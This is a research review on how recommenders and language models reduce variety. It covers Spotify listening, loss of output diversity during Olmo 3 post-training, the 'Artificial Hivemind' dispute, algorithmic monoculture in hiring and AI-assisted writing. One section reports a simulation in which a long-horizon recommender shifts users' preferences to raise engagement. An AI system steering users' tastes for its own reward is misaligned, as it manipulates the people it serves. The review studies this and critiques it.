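Earlier studies of what platforms show their users reached mixed conclusions. Jiang and colleagues cite three of them. The first found that on the film site MovieLens, both the recommended films and the films people engaged with became less diverse over time. The second found that online news services were associated with greater political polarisation between users, but also with more exposure to the side each user liked less. The third found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers on Facebook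 than the algorithm did.

### What people listen to

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined 28 days of listening data. The data cover more than 100 million users and about 70 billion plays, though the main comparisons include only paying subscribers. The researchers gave songs similar embeddings if they often appeared on the same playlists. They then averaged the embeddings of all the songs a person had played and measured how closely, on average, each song matched this centre. Lower scores mean more varied listening. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1, while someone who divides their time equally between two songs whose embeddings are at right angles scores about 0.71.

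Each user received one score for the variety of the music they had found themselves, by searching or from their own collections, and another for the variety of the music the service had chosen. For the vast majority, the music they found themselves was more varied. Users whose listening became more varied over a year had also shifted away from the service's selections.

This pattern could arise because the recommender narrows people's listening, or because people use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. They also count playlists compiled by editors as music chosen by the service, so the difference isn't purely an effect of algorithms.

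They also found that, among people who listened about equally often, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify and up to 35 points more likely to start paying for it. A company might therefore harm its long-term interests by narrowing people's listening. But perhaps music lovers tend both to listen widely and to stay, in which case adding variety to everyone's recommendations wouldn't keep more subscribers.

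In a separate randomised experiment on Spotify, some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to, while others received the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalisation made people stream more podcasts and reduced the variety in the average person's streams, but it increased variety across all users. The opposite happened in the three towns that adopted the same purchasing software, where each library gained genres while the region lost them.

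The podcast experiment compares personalised recommendations with popular ones, so it doesn't show whether people would choose more variety with no recommendations. Some research suggests they might choose less. Anderson and colleagues cite Zhou and others, who found that YouTube's recommendations increased the diversity of video views in 2010, and Datta and others, who found that people listened to a wider range of music once they used streaming services. The second result is about streaming as a whole, including access to a huge catalogue, and not only about recommendations. Anderson and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Fleder and Hosanagar, who found that recommenders reduced the overall diversity of sales.

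The effect may depend on the listener. *Follow the guides* (2021) divides users of music platforms into four groups and reports that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors can push the variety of listening in opposite directions, depending on the group. The paper also compares users' listening with the output of popular French radio stations over the same period. The stations usually repeated songs more than users did but often played more songs by less popular artists. Whether streaming has narrowed what people hear therefore depends on whether one measures repetition or exposure to less popular artists, and on what people would otherwise listen to.

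### Whether recommenders change what people want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender has an incentive to change people's tastes if some tastes produce more engagement than others. Changing a user's future preferences doesn't help a system that maximises only the next reaction, but it can help one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps. Such a system might steer people towards subjects it has more content on, or towards tastes that make their choices easier to predict.

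In the simulation, a user picks an item $x$ with probability proportional to its share of the list times $e^{\beta v(x)}$, where $v(x)$ is the item's value to the user. A higher $\beta$ makes the user more predictable. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of two items, with values of 1 and 0. The user picks the better item 73 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$ and 98 per cent of the time with $\beta=4$. Average engagement therefore rises from 0.73 to 0.98, although the recommendations are no better. If the system can move the user's tastes to a region where $\beta$ is 4, it gains this extra engagement at every later step.

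Carroll and colleagues built two such regions into their simulation, with $\beta$ peaking at 1 in one and at 4 in the other. The long-horizon system drove users strongly away from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one place. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction but much less. Total engagement was 7.49 for the long-horizon system and 5.71 for the short-sighted one.

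Carroll and colleagues also calculated how much the users would have valued the same items if they had kept their original preferences. By this standard the short-sighted system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon one −0.08. The order was the same under a second standard, based on how preferences would have drifted under random recommendations.

When they added both standards to the long-horizon system's objective, its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21 and its engagement fell to 5.28. They describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, and a company paid by advertisers might not accept it willingly. The added terms can also disadvantage users by making a recommender less likely to help them develop new interests.

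The simulation supports the argument that the incentive exists, but it can't show how strongly real platforms act on it. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would gain from shifting users' preferences, and they assumed that users' tastes drift towards ones that suit the content they expect to see. All the users started with similar preferences, so the experiment is better evidence that a recommender can shift a group's preferences than that it reduces differences between people. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

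A field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides some causal evidence that ranking can change political views. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the ranked feed.

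The result helps explain why turning off Facebook's ranking changed so little, since a ranked feed may have effects that outlast it. The result shows a shift in one direction rather than a narrower range of opinions, and it doesn't establish that X gained engagement by making users more predictable. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the platform's predictions became more accurate for the people they assigned to the ranked feed, and whether the extra engagement came from those same people.

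## Loss of variety when language models are trained for reward

Reinforcement learning on a language model involves a feedback loop like the one in recommender systems. If the model stops writing an answer, that answer can't be scored, so training is unlikely to bring it back. In many cases, the mathematics of this process predicts that output will concentrate on fewer answers. Measurements on real models show how much variety is lost, at which stage, and whether useful answers are lost too.

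In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues published an early measurement of how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects variety. In this method, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores the language model's output. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, this training made a model's answers more alike, both for the same question and across different questions. Later studies pointed to other stages of training. One traced the loss of variety in reasoning tasks to fine-tuning on example answers, and another found that variety in storytelling fell most when models trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

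### Following one family of models through training

To compare the stages, Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released the intermediate versions, or checkpoints, as well as the finished models. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model, three came from the "Think" line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three came from the "Instruct" line, which answers directly. Both lines go through the same three stages of post-training. The other six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

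Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, which covered summaries, programs, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested questions. After removing the written-out reasoning, the researchers measured the variety of the final answers by their wording, the average distance between their embeddings, whether they contradicted one another, and their Vendi score.

The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

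| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent on average. In the other two lines, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen answers varied less in meaning than two completely different answers would. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell to 1.3.

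### Why the training data matters as well as the reward

The Think line lost most of its variety before it was trained for reward. During fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Think's 2.3 million examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the answers were too similar. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources.

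Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. Think had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety, and training on the broader examples reduced that loss to 38 per cent. Fine-tuning can therefore increase variety, at least in a model that has lost a lot of it.

However, the study didn't vary the number of sources alone. Instruct's examples also include calls to outside software and leave out the reasoning, unlike the other set. Instruct also lost most of its advantage in the next stage, and the two lines ended up at similar levels. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it ends up.

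The 93 per cent figure for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reward by itself is nearly harmless, because these models also learned much less. A model whose behaviour has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered between 50 and 61 per cent of problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the reward and the model it started from. When applied to Instruct, it removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where a program checks the answer. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for working programs kept 88 per cent of their variety, while the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent. Reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety of Think's answers, perhaps because little variety remained before it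 began.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers so similar. When they made the models skip the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 per cent on GSM8K and 32 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The answers stayed as similar as before on almost every task, although stories became slightly more varied.

### Separating lost mistakes from lost alternatives

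For the six sets of tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated genuine narrowing from the removal of mistakes. They divided the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers. For example, if the average distance between all answers drops from 0.40 to 0.15, and the average distance between correct answers drops from 0.30 to 0.14, the falls are 0.25 and 0.16. Genuine narrowing then accounts for 64 per cent of the loss, and the removal of mistakes accounts for the rest.

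| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The high figure for IFEval makes sense, since a text can satisfy a formatting instruction with almost any content. The low figure for HumanEval depends on how one measures the difference between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared code structure, Think's correct programs looked much more alike than the base model's, although the two figures they quote come from different sets of problems.

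A lack of variety among correct answers also limits how much voting improves accuracy. Voting is a common method that involves asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. With 16 attempts on GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93 per cent of the time. In another comparison, on algebra problems, two models were each right about 49 per cent of the time. Voting added 15 points for the one with twice as much variety among its correct answers and 7 for the other. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

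The wording of Think's stories became more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct phrases, but their meanings became more alike. The average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score, another measure of diversity, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

The language model used as a judge rated the stories from Think and Instruct better than the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The trained models are probably the better choice for someone who wants one story, but may not be for someone who wants ten different plots to choose from.

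### Many attempts at the same problem

The best-known claim about loss of variety in reasoning models concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually do better than base models with one attempt, but Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models do better when both get many attempts.

A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a trained model always solves 80 of 100 problems and never solves the other 20, while the base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80 and the base model about 5. With 32 attempts, the base model solves about 81, and with 100 attempts, more than 99. Training has made the model reliable on 80 problems but has removed the small chance it had of solving the other 20.

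On one reading of such results, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The Olmo 3 results for GSM8K fit this reading. Every checkpoint, including the base model, solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, although single-attempt success rates ranged from about 50 to 93 per cent. But these problems are so easy that nearly every model can solve almost all of them within 16 attempts, so the results can't show whether training makes a model lose the ability to solve harder ones.

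The same reversal can happen between two trained models. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7 per cent of problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81.2 per cent. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2 per cent and Think 95.7 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Dang and others in which fine-tuning on examples raised pass@1 and lowered pass@k. So if a trained model has had other kinds of post-training besides reinforcement learning, a base model's lead after many attempts doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

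Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. If the answer is a small whole number, hundreds of attempts give the model many chances to reach it through faulty reasoning. A model that is right once in a hundred tries is also not much use unless someone can recognise the correct attempt.

### Counting different solutions

A model can keep its pass@k and still lose most of its ways of solving a problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several solutions. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. In one type of problem, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, and each valid colouring counts as a separate solution.

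Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, this equals

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Two equally common solutions give a score of 0.5. If one of them makes up 90 per cent of the correct answers, the score is 0.18. The calculation leaves out wrong answers, so the score doesn't drop merely because a model makes fewer mistakes.

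D'Aliberti and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on five types of problem. Variety among correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 unseen programming problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms. The rewards treated all correct solutions equally, so they attribute the loss to the process that Sinha and colleagues described, in which a solution that is slightly more common early in training gets more practice and becomes more common still.

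They also tested seven leading commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three easiest levels, these models got 99 per cent of answers right, but their average variety score was only 0.23. One very small model scored 0.57, though it answered only 27 per cent of its problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a harder set of colouring problems every time, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More attempts didn't increase variety much. On the programming problems, about 500 attempts produced between one and four different solutions out of several hundred.

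The results for the leading models don't show that reward caused the concentration, because they include only the finished versions. If a user needs only one valid colouring, it matters little which one they get. The loss of variety matters more when the user has a preference that the program doesn't check, such as avoiding a certain supplier.

### Whether users can still ask for the alternatives

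A narrow set of default answers would matter less if users could get other answers by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether they can in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one value at a time, and set aside some questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

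When fine-tuned on examples, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt told them to. Preference training of GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 had the same two effects. In both cases, the models lost more of their ability to switch sides when the KL penalty was weaker.

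Dierking and colleagues then asked the models to identify which action matched a given value. When a model failed to switch sides on a question, it usually also failed to identify the matching action, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss. Further training on the identification task restored much of the models' ability to switch sides, while their default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. A developer could therefore give a model a narrow default while keeping other views available.

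The experiment used a deliberately one-sided training signal, whereas commercial developers combine many objectives. The models also lost variety more slowly when they wrote in their own words. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action from a list could still write arguments for it.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using models from several companies often fails to restore variety, because different models favour similar answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each.

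The similarity of two answers was measured as the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Among 25 models examined in detail, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. In one case, two models returned the same motto word for word, though both belonged to the Qwen family.

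In the paper's main example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The paper describes the answers as forming "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models and 750 answers. A language model recorded what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, sculptors in 18.4 per cent, pickpockets in 16.4 per cent and weavers in 13.6 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several metaphors. In the answers they had from 43 of the original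 models, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but correcting it barely makes the models look more varied. Of the new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, fewer than two equal clusters would give. A better defence of the models is that time is an unusually narrow subject. It ranked as the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, measured by how similar each model's own answers were to one another.

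### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues' more general criticism is of the baseline, which is the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will nearly always look more alike than that. This would be true of any competent writer's answers. A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

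The researchers used two methods to find pairs of the original models' answers that expressed different ideas. A language model sorted the answers to 15 questions by main idea, and a clustering program grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 questions. The typical similarity within these pairs was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold above which Jiang and colleagues had treated answers as converging.

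An effect remains after this adjustment. In the original paper, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even under a sampling method designed to add variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. In the newer models, the similarity between answers from the same model to the same question still averaged 0.805.

But the excess is difficult to interpret. The original figure covers all pairs, including those that express the same idea, and people who answer the same question also repeat one another's ideas. Showing that models are less varied than people requires putting the same questions to both, and Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers. A group of people might also favour rivers, which have stood for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small human comparison with paid online participants, but left out the results because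 they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The comparison could also hide some homogeneity, because the pairs with different ideas all came from language models. If models share a writing style, those pairs would be more similar too, and the threshold would look easier to reach than it would be for human writers.

A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims about the two clusters, the baseline and the need to change training. It doesn't cite Schaeffer and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the revisions were a response to them.

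### A rough comparison with human poets

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. The Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

The researchers ranked each model's words by the number of poems in which they appeared. The top 1 per cent of words accounted for 46 to 62 per cent of all appearances, compared with 25 per cent in a collection of published human poems. For pairs of rhyming words, the figures were 31 to 50 per cent for the models and 12 per cent for the human poets.

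This gap probably exaggerates the real difference. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, and it doesn't match the models' mixture of forms and subjects. A larger collection also contains more rare words, so its top 1 per cent includes more words and tends to account for a larger share of the total. All the human poems had also been chosen by editors, while the models' poems had not.

The poems also differed between model families, which complicates the idea that all models converge on the same output. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Each family also had words that no other family used. Two models can therefore be repetitive in different ways, and a reader who uses both will see more variety than either provides alone. In ModeBench, too, combining answers from two independent models produced a larger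 number of different solutions than using one.

### Reward models as a possible cause

Jiang and colleagues don't establish why different models give similar answers. Shared training data, imitation of one another's output and similar post-training are possible causes. Another of their results shows how reward could contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The scores agreed less well with the human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good.

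Any imperfect scorer would show some of this drop, because small differences in quality are harder to rank than large ones. But when the KL penalty is weak, training can turn even a small scoring error into a large difference in probability between answers. Companies whose reward models make the same errors would then push their language models towards the same answers.

To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare models before and after reward training. Jiang and colleagues plan to extend their questions to models without instruction training and measure the effects of different kinds of post-training. If base models from different companies already mention rivers far more often than weavers, much of the similarity must come from the text they were trained on.

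## When many people and institutions rely on the same models

If every company's language model compares time to a river, readers see fewer metaphors. The stakes are higher when many employers use the same model to choose staff, because an applicant it underrates may have nowhere else to apply.

Sharing a tool can make results alike even if nobody has optimised the tool for a poor proxy. The effect of sharing is the similarity that would disappear if every institution instead had its own independently built tool of the same quality. Any remaining similarity would have another cause, such as training that pushes all the tools towards the same answers, or all the tools being right.

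### A shared ranking that leaves employers worse off

Suppose two libraries each want to hire one cataloguer, and three people apply. Anna would be worth 30 to either library, Ben 20 and Carla 10, but the libraries don't know these values. A coin toss decides which library hires first, and each library hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

Two libraries can each draw up their own ranking of Anna, Ben and Carla or buy one from a company. A library's own ranking is correct 60 per cent of the time, swaps Anna and Ben 20 per cent of the time, and swaps Ben and Carla the other 20 per cent. The company's ranking is correct 64 per cent of the time and makes each swap 18 per cent of the time. If both libraries buy, they get the same list.

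The table gives the average value of the person a library hires.

| | Other library uses its own ranking | Other library buys the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Use own ranking | 24.20 | 24.08 |
| Buy the ranking | 24.38 | 24.10 |

Buying is better whatever the other library does, so both buy and each gets 24.10. If neither had bought, each would have got 24.20.

With the shared list, the libraries hire Carla instead of Ben whenever the list puts her above him, which is 18 per cent of the time. With separate lists, they do so only if the first library hires Anna (80 per cent) and the second has swapped Ben and Carla (20 per cent), which happens 16 per cent of the time. Separate mistakes can cancel out. If the first library overrates Ben and hires him, the second takes Anna, even if it has underrated Ben.

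Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and they compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower. Earlier warnings about monoculture relied on the analogy with crop disease, but in this model the employers lose out under ordinary conditions.

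Their theorem applies to two employers. However accurate the employers' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking exists that each employer will choose to use, although both would do better if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, the employer who hires second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

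Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, the first condition never holds and monoculture has no effect.

The loss can be very small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a case with three employers in which each gets about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. They also calculate a case with two employers in which the loss is about 4 per cent. In the library example, the paradox occurs only if the company makes each kind of swap between 16 and about 18 per cent of the time. A more accurate list would leave both libraries better off.

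Later papers suggest the damage to employers is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an exact bound on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that total welfare can improve greatly if employers use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it.

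*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a well-built shared tool can outperform separate ones. In its simulations, each employer estimates a candidate's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If ten employers average their estimates, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16, and every employer can use the more accurate figure. But if the employers dismiss their own recruiters once they have the shared score, no one will make the independent estimates it depends on.

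These are purely effects of sharing. The errors in the models are random noise, and nobody has optimised a misleading proxy.

### When every employer rejects the same person

The sum of employers' gains says little about what happens to any one applicant. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases in which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by comparing how often everyone rejects the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

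$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{every employer rejects the applicant})}{\prod_i \Pr(\text{employer } i \text{ rejects the applicant})}$$

If three libraries each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5 per cent of applicants will be rejected by all three, and $H$ is 1. If the libraries all use the same program with the same criteria, they reject the same 50 per cent, which is four times as many, and $H$ is 4.

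A value above 1 isn't always unjust. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of people who are turned down for jobs as lawyers because they haven't passed the bar exam. Human managers also reject many of the same people, because they look for similar qualities or share prejudices. But some employers are more prejudiced than others. In research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who faced discrimination at one firm might well have avoided it at another.

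"Picking on the Same Person: Does Algorithmic Monoculture Lead to Outcome Homogenization?" tested the hypothesis that systems with common components produce more homogeneous outcomes. On three datasets used to study fairness, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Training only a simple classifier on top of the shared model consistently led to more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning the model itself. Two employers can therefore start from the same model and still treat applicants differently, depending on how they adapt it.

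### Whether different language models make different mistakes

If models from different companies made independent mistakes, employers could avoid the problem by choosing different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes are independent by comparing more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

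Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions, or they may fail mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also mislead many people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

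They also asked 20 models to rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each chose a quarter at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent got none. If they all used the same model, 75 per cent would get none.

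Part of that exclusion is appropriate, since some of the CVs didn't fit the job. The first simulation also lets every employer interview the same people without having to consider anyone else. Kim and colleagues therefore simulated a market in which 30 employers with one job each competed for 60 applicants. The effects on employers now differed from the effects on applicants.

- Employers did worst when they all used the same model, because the best applicants were less likely to find a job. They did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity.
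- Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked more under a single shared model. Several employers wanted the same people, who could choose among the offers.
- Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

A single model therefore takes away much of the benefit of persistence. That's bad for someone who can apply everywhere, but it reduces their advantage over someone who can't.

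### Separating shared tools from shared training

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which cause matters. The study used ten models from ten providers, so any agreement among them couldn't come from employers buying the same tool. It also tested each model before and after post-training.

Each of the ten models chose which of two people to invite for an interview. The researchers built the job descriptions and profiles from real labour-market data for 76 occupations, and varied one person's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that person as excluded if at least nine models picked them less than half the time.

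The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent among the base models and 17.3 per cent after post-training. If each model had a fixed preference set by its own coin toss, nine or more of the ten would reject the same person about 1 per cent of the time. If all ten always agreed, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

Most of the rise in agreement had nothing to do with race, gender or age. How well an applicant's previous job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 per cent after post-training. The models had probably become better at spotting the stronger applicant. Employers want this, but it also means a slightly weaker applicant loses to the same rival every time.

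Age bias is harder to defend. In eight of the ten models, post-training made older applicants less likely to get an interview. After post-training, 20.1 per cent of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of the Olmo models and found that fine-tuning on examples produced both the added age bias and the largest improvement in judging applicants. That stage doesn't maximise a reward, so the result supports an effect of common training rather than of reward in particular.

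The profiles were short lists of facts rather than full CVs, and the largest model had 35 billion parameters. Real employers may also combine a model's choice with an interview or a manager's opinion. Still, buying models from different companies would not have restored the variety these models lost in training.

### Stories written with the same assistant

Many more people use language models for writing than for hiring. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI.

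| Change compared with writers working alone | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" covers how well the story suited its readers and how likely a publisher would be to develop it into a book. The similarity scale runs from 0 to 100, but the scores of people working alone covered a range of only 8.1 points. AI ideas moved stories towards the average by about a tenth of that range.

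The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a word-association test of creativity. With five ideas available, their stories were about as good as those of the high scorers, who gained little. Each writer had a reason to accept help, but the stories as a whole were less varied.

The stories also resembled the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stuck close to their starting point. The experiment doesn't show how much of the similarity between stories came from sharing a tool. People who received ideas from a single human author might also have written similar stories. If GPT-4 had offered ideas as varied as people's own, sharing it might have reduced the variety of stories only slightly. To separate the explanations, researchers would need one group that received ideas from other people and another in which each writer used a different model.

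*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies of this kind and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the increase as $d=0.334$, which means that average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI than without it. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the human group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

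Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip. Some of the studies compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and also found a small reduction in variety. A few found that people's ideas stayed more alike on new tasks after they stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the evidence on lasting effects and real-world use as tentative because it comes from few studies.

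Dolan also reports on a study that compared chatbots with people, which *Artificial Hivemind* did not do. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests, and the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

The loss can affect style even when people supply all the ideas themselves. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used language models to rewrite Reddit posts and scientific papers, then measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from one text to another. The variance fell significantly in both collections. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the fall were roughly 7 to 22 per cent in one comparison and 17 to 43 per cent in another. Variance also fell when the models were told only to correct syntax and grammar. Some of this may be welcome if the models mainly untangled unreadable sentences.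 Most people don't accept every change to every text, so everyday use probably narrows style less.

### Resistance, and cases where variety grew

People can resist the habits of the models they use. In early 2024, researchers and journalists pointed out that ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in 2025 that several of these words became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon afterwards. Authors may have stopped using ChatGPT for their abstracts, edited its output more carefully or asked it to avoid those words. But "significant", a less noticeable word that ChatGPT also overuses, kept becoming more common. Resistance therefore seems to work best against habits that readers can easily recognise.

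AI ideas can also increase the variety of a group's ideas. In an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), more than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, with some AI-generated examples mixed in. When the share of AI examples was high, the group's ideas became more diverse, but individual ideas were no more creative. Doshi and Hauser found roughly the reverse in their experiment, where people built on a starting point from the AI. Ashkinaze's participants only had to add another idea to a list, and a strange example may have prompted them to think of less obvious uses.

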